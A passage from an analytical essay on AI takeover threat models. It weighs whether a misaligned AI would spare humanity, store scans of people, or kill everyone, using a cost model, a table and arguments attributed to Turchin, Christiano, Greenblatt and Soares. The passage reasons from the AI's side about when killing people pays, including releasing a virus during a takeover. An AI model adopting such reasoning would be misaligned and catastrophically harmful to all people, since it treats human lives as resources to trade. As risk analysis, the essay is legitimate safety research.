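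The few yottabytes in the commenter's proposal would hold little detail about each person's brain. One yottabyte is $10^{24}$ bytes, or about 125 terabytes for each of eight billion people. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so that is little more than one byte per connection, which might be enough to record which neurons connect and roughly how strongly. If memory also depends on finer chemical detail, the AI would need far more storage, though storage would be the easiest part of the problem for it to solve.

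A scan also records only one moment, so it can't show how people would have responded to later events unless the AI can run it as a working mind. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that simulations teach an AI nothing new, and gives the example of a program that plays chess against itself. The example counts against this claim, because chess programs have discovered strong strategies that way. But those programs had the complete rules of chess, whereas an AI with poor scans would lack some of the rules of human behaviour. Living people therefore become less valuable as a source of information as the scans become more complete.

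Turchin argues that scanning brains would take a lot of resources for a very young AI, so it might have to keep people alive until it could get the equipment, and by then their atoms would be worth less to it. The commenter agreed that scanning might be demanding early on, but replied that by the time an AI could freeze bodies or preserve them in plastic on a large scale, doing so should take very few resources compared with building homes in space. Both could be right, since freezing is easier than scanning but leaves the harder problem of revival for later.

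An AI that releases a deadly virus in the middle of a takeover would have no time to make copies or records of people. It would destroy information that it couldn't recover, so the extinction would be irreversible for the AI as well as for its victims, and option preservation would count against releasing the virus. But people are also most dangerous to the AI during a takeover, so it might accept the loss to win.

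### Sparing, storing or keeping nothing

A simple model combines these considerations. Let *p* be the chance that the AI will later have a use for living people, and *v* what they would be worth to it then. The AI loses *c* by sparing everyone, where *c* includes the delay, the resources people use and any threat they pose. It spends *s* on making and keeping records. If it needs people later, it spends *r* on restoring them from the records, and *q* is the chance that the restored people serve its purpose.

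Sparing people is worth *pv* − *c* to the AI, storing them is worth *p*(*qv* − *r*) − *s*, and killing them without keeping records is worth 0. The AI prefers sparing to storing only if

$$c - s < p\,[(1-q)\,v + r]$$

and it prefers sparing to keeping nothing only if *pv* > *c*. The table uses invented numbers, with *p* = 1%, *v* = 1,000 and *s* = 1, except in the last row, where *p* is 0.

| Situation | Spare everyone | Kill and store records | Best for the AI |
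|---|---|---|---|
| Poor records: *q* = 0.6, *r* = 100, *c* = 5 | 5 | 4 | Spare |
| Better records: *q* = 0.9, *r* = 100, *c* = 5 | 5 | 7 | Store |
| Better records, sparing is cheaper: *q* = 0.9, *r* = 100, *c* = 2 | 8 | 7 | Spare |
| Perfect records, restoring is cheaper too: *q* = 1, *r* = 10, *c* = 2 | 8 | 8.9 | Store |
| No possible use for people: *p* = 0, *c* = 2 | −2 | −1 | Keep nothing |

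The AI's best choice switches back and forth as its technology improves, so greater capability doesn't always make killing more attractive. But it steadily reduces what the AI loses by choosing storage. Once records are perfect and restoring people takes no resources, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and the AI spares people only if doing so takes fewer resources than recording them.

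The last row shows why people aren't necessarily safe just because the AI would lose little by sparing them. If people have no possible use, *pv* is zero, and sparing them is a mistake from the AI's point of view whether it loses 2 or a trillionth of 2 by doing so. Sparing them has to have some positive value to the AI, or the AI has to lose nothing by it.

Chakrabarti's argument that resurrection might take more resources than preservation also looks weaker in this model. Sparing people uses resources now, whatever happens later, but restoring them uses resources only if the AI turns out to need them. If the chance of needing them is 1%, and restoring them would take 50 times the resources of sparing them, the expected resources for restoration are half those for sparing. His argument is stronger if the AI might need people at short notice, because children take years to raise before they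 can do anything an alien would pay for. It is also stronger if the AI would first have to rebuild the ecosystem that fed people before it could restore them.

The model is far too simple to predict whether an AI would kill everyone. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) lists conditions that a model must meet before it can help to evaluate a common argument that extreme optimisation leads to extinction. One is that human concepts such as "humans" or "harm" can't be basic items in the model. This model fails that condition because "living people" and "records" are basic items in it. It also counts a death as no loss in every row where people die. None of its numbers depend on whether a restored person could be the same being.

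### As the AI grows richer

Turchin's argument about wealth points in the opposite direction from the argument about storage. He thinks killing people is most useful to the AI during the takeover, and still very useful while it is building a Dyson sphere and wants Earth's atoms. Once the sphere is complete, he puts the gain at about a trillionth of the AI's resources, the share of sunlight it would lose by leaving a hole for Earth. For an AI that spans a galaxy, he puts the fraction at about $10^{-35}$. Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the sun's light, so the loss from the hole would be several hundred times larger than he says, but still tiny.

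He also suggests an alternative to leaving Earth alone that would use few resources. A space station with an apartment for everyone might need 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, a billionth of Earth's volume, or about 125 cubic metres per person.

The commenter replied that Turchin should look at the absolute gain from killing people, which would rise because a galactic AI could do more with the matter people use than a smaller AI could. Turchin answered that another piece of matter is unlikely to change the fate of an AI that already has 100 billion stars.

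The disagreement depends on how the AI values additional resources. If it has an amount *W* and values it at log *W*, giving up a small amount *a* reduces that value by about *a*/*W*, which shrinks as *W* grows. If it values every unit equally, the loss is always *a*. A paperclip maximiser is of the second kind, since each extra paperclip counts as much as the last.

People can also become less useful to an AI as it grows richer. Once an AI of the first kind is rich, it cares less about what an alien would give it, just as it cares less about the resources needed to keep people. Turchin avoids this problem by arguing that sparing people lowers the AI's risk of being destroyed, which a rich AI has as much reason to want as a poor one. His argument therefore needs a danger that wealth doesn't remove. Simulators might pose one, since an AI can't protect itself from whoever runs the computer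 it is on.

The figure of a billionth also holds only if the AI is extremely patient. The AI in the shutdown example discounted the future by a factor of 0.99 a year. That AI would lose about 0.08% of everything it cares about from a month's delay, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. This loss is still well below the 2% in Turchin's estimate, but it would outweigh any motive as weak as those Greenblatt usually has in mind.

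AIs could give up even more by sparing people if they are competing with each other. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. AI society as a whole loses almost nothing by waiting a few days, but one AI that moves a few days faster than its rivals can end up with a much larger share. Each AI might therefore be willing to spare people only if the others did too.

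### Where a small reason could come from

An AI would need a reason to give up even a tiny share of its resources for humans, and much of the dispute is about whether it would have one. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on protecting wild places and on respecting gods they don't believe in. He suspects most minds have messy preferences, so he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that an AI wouldn't care about its creators at all. He could accept a 50% chance that it would care, but not one as low as 10%. Soares thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

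A commenter on Greenblatt's post gives a good reason to doubt that slight caring would be enough. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly prefers a living Earth to an empty one might still prefer another galaxy to either. Greenblatt replied that by a small motive he means a willingness to actually give up a billionth of the AI's resources, and that people often show this kind of willingness. Even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

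That answers the objection by definition, but it makes the 85% figure harder to accept, because the motive must now outweigh the AI's other uses for a great many stars. People do have motives that strong, but largely because they think it is wrong to kill someone for what he owns, and an indifferent AI has no such belief.

A small amount of human influence on an AI's goal might not help either. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study capable agents that pursue a fixed goal defined only by outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A random or very simple policy is safe under the same conditions because it isn't competent enough to do much damage. They define catastrophe as a very low score on what the designers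 value. That could include a world where people survive in shelters, so the theorem doesn't show that everyone would die. But it suggests that a capable AI with a little concern for something resembling people may not do what people would want. Soares expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he also counts as killing everyone.
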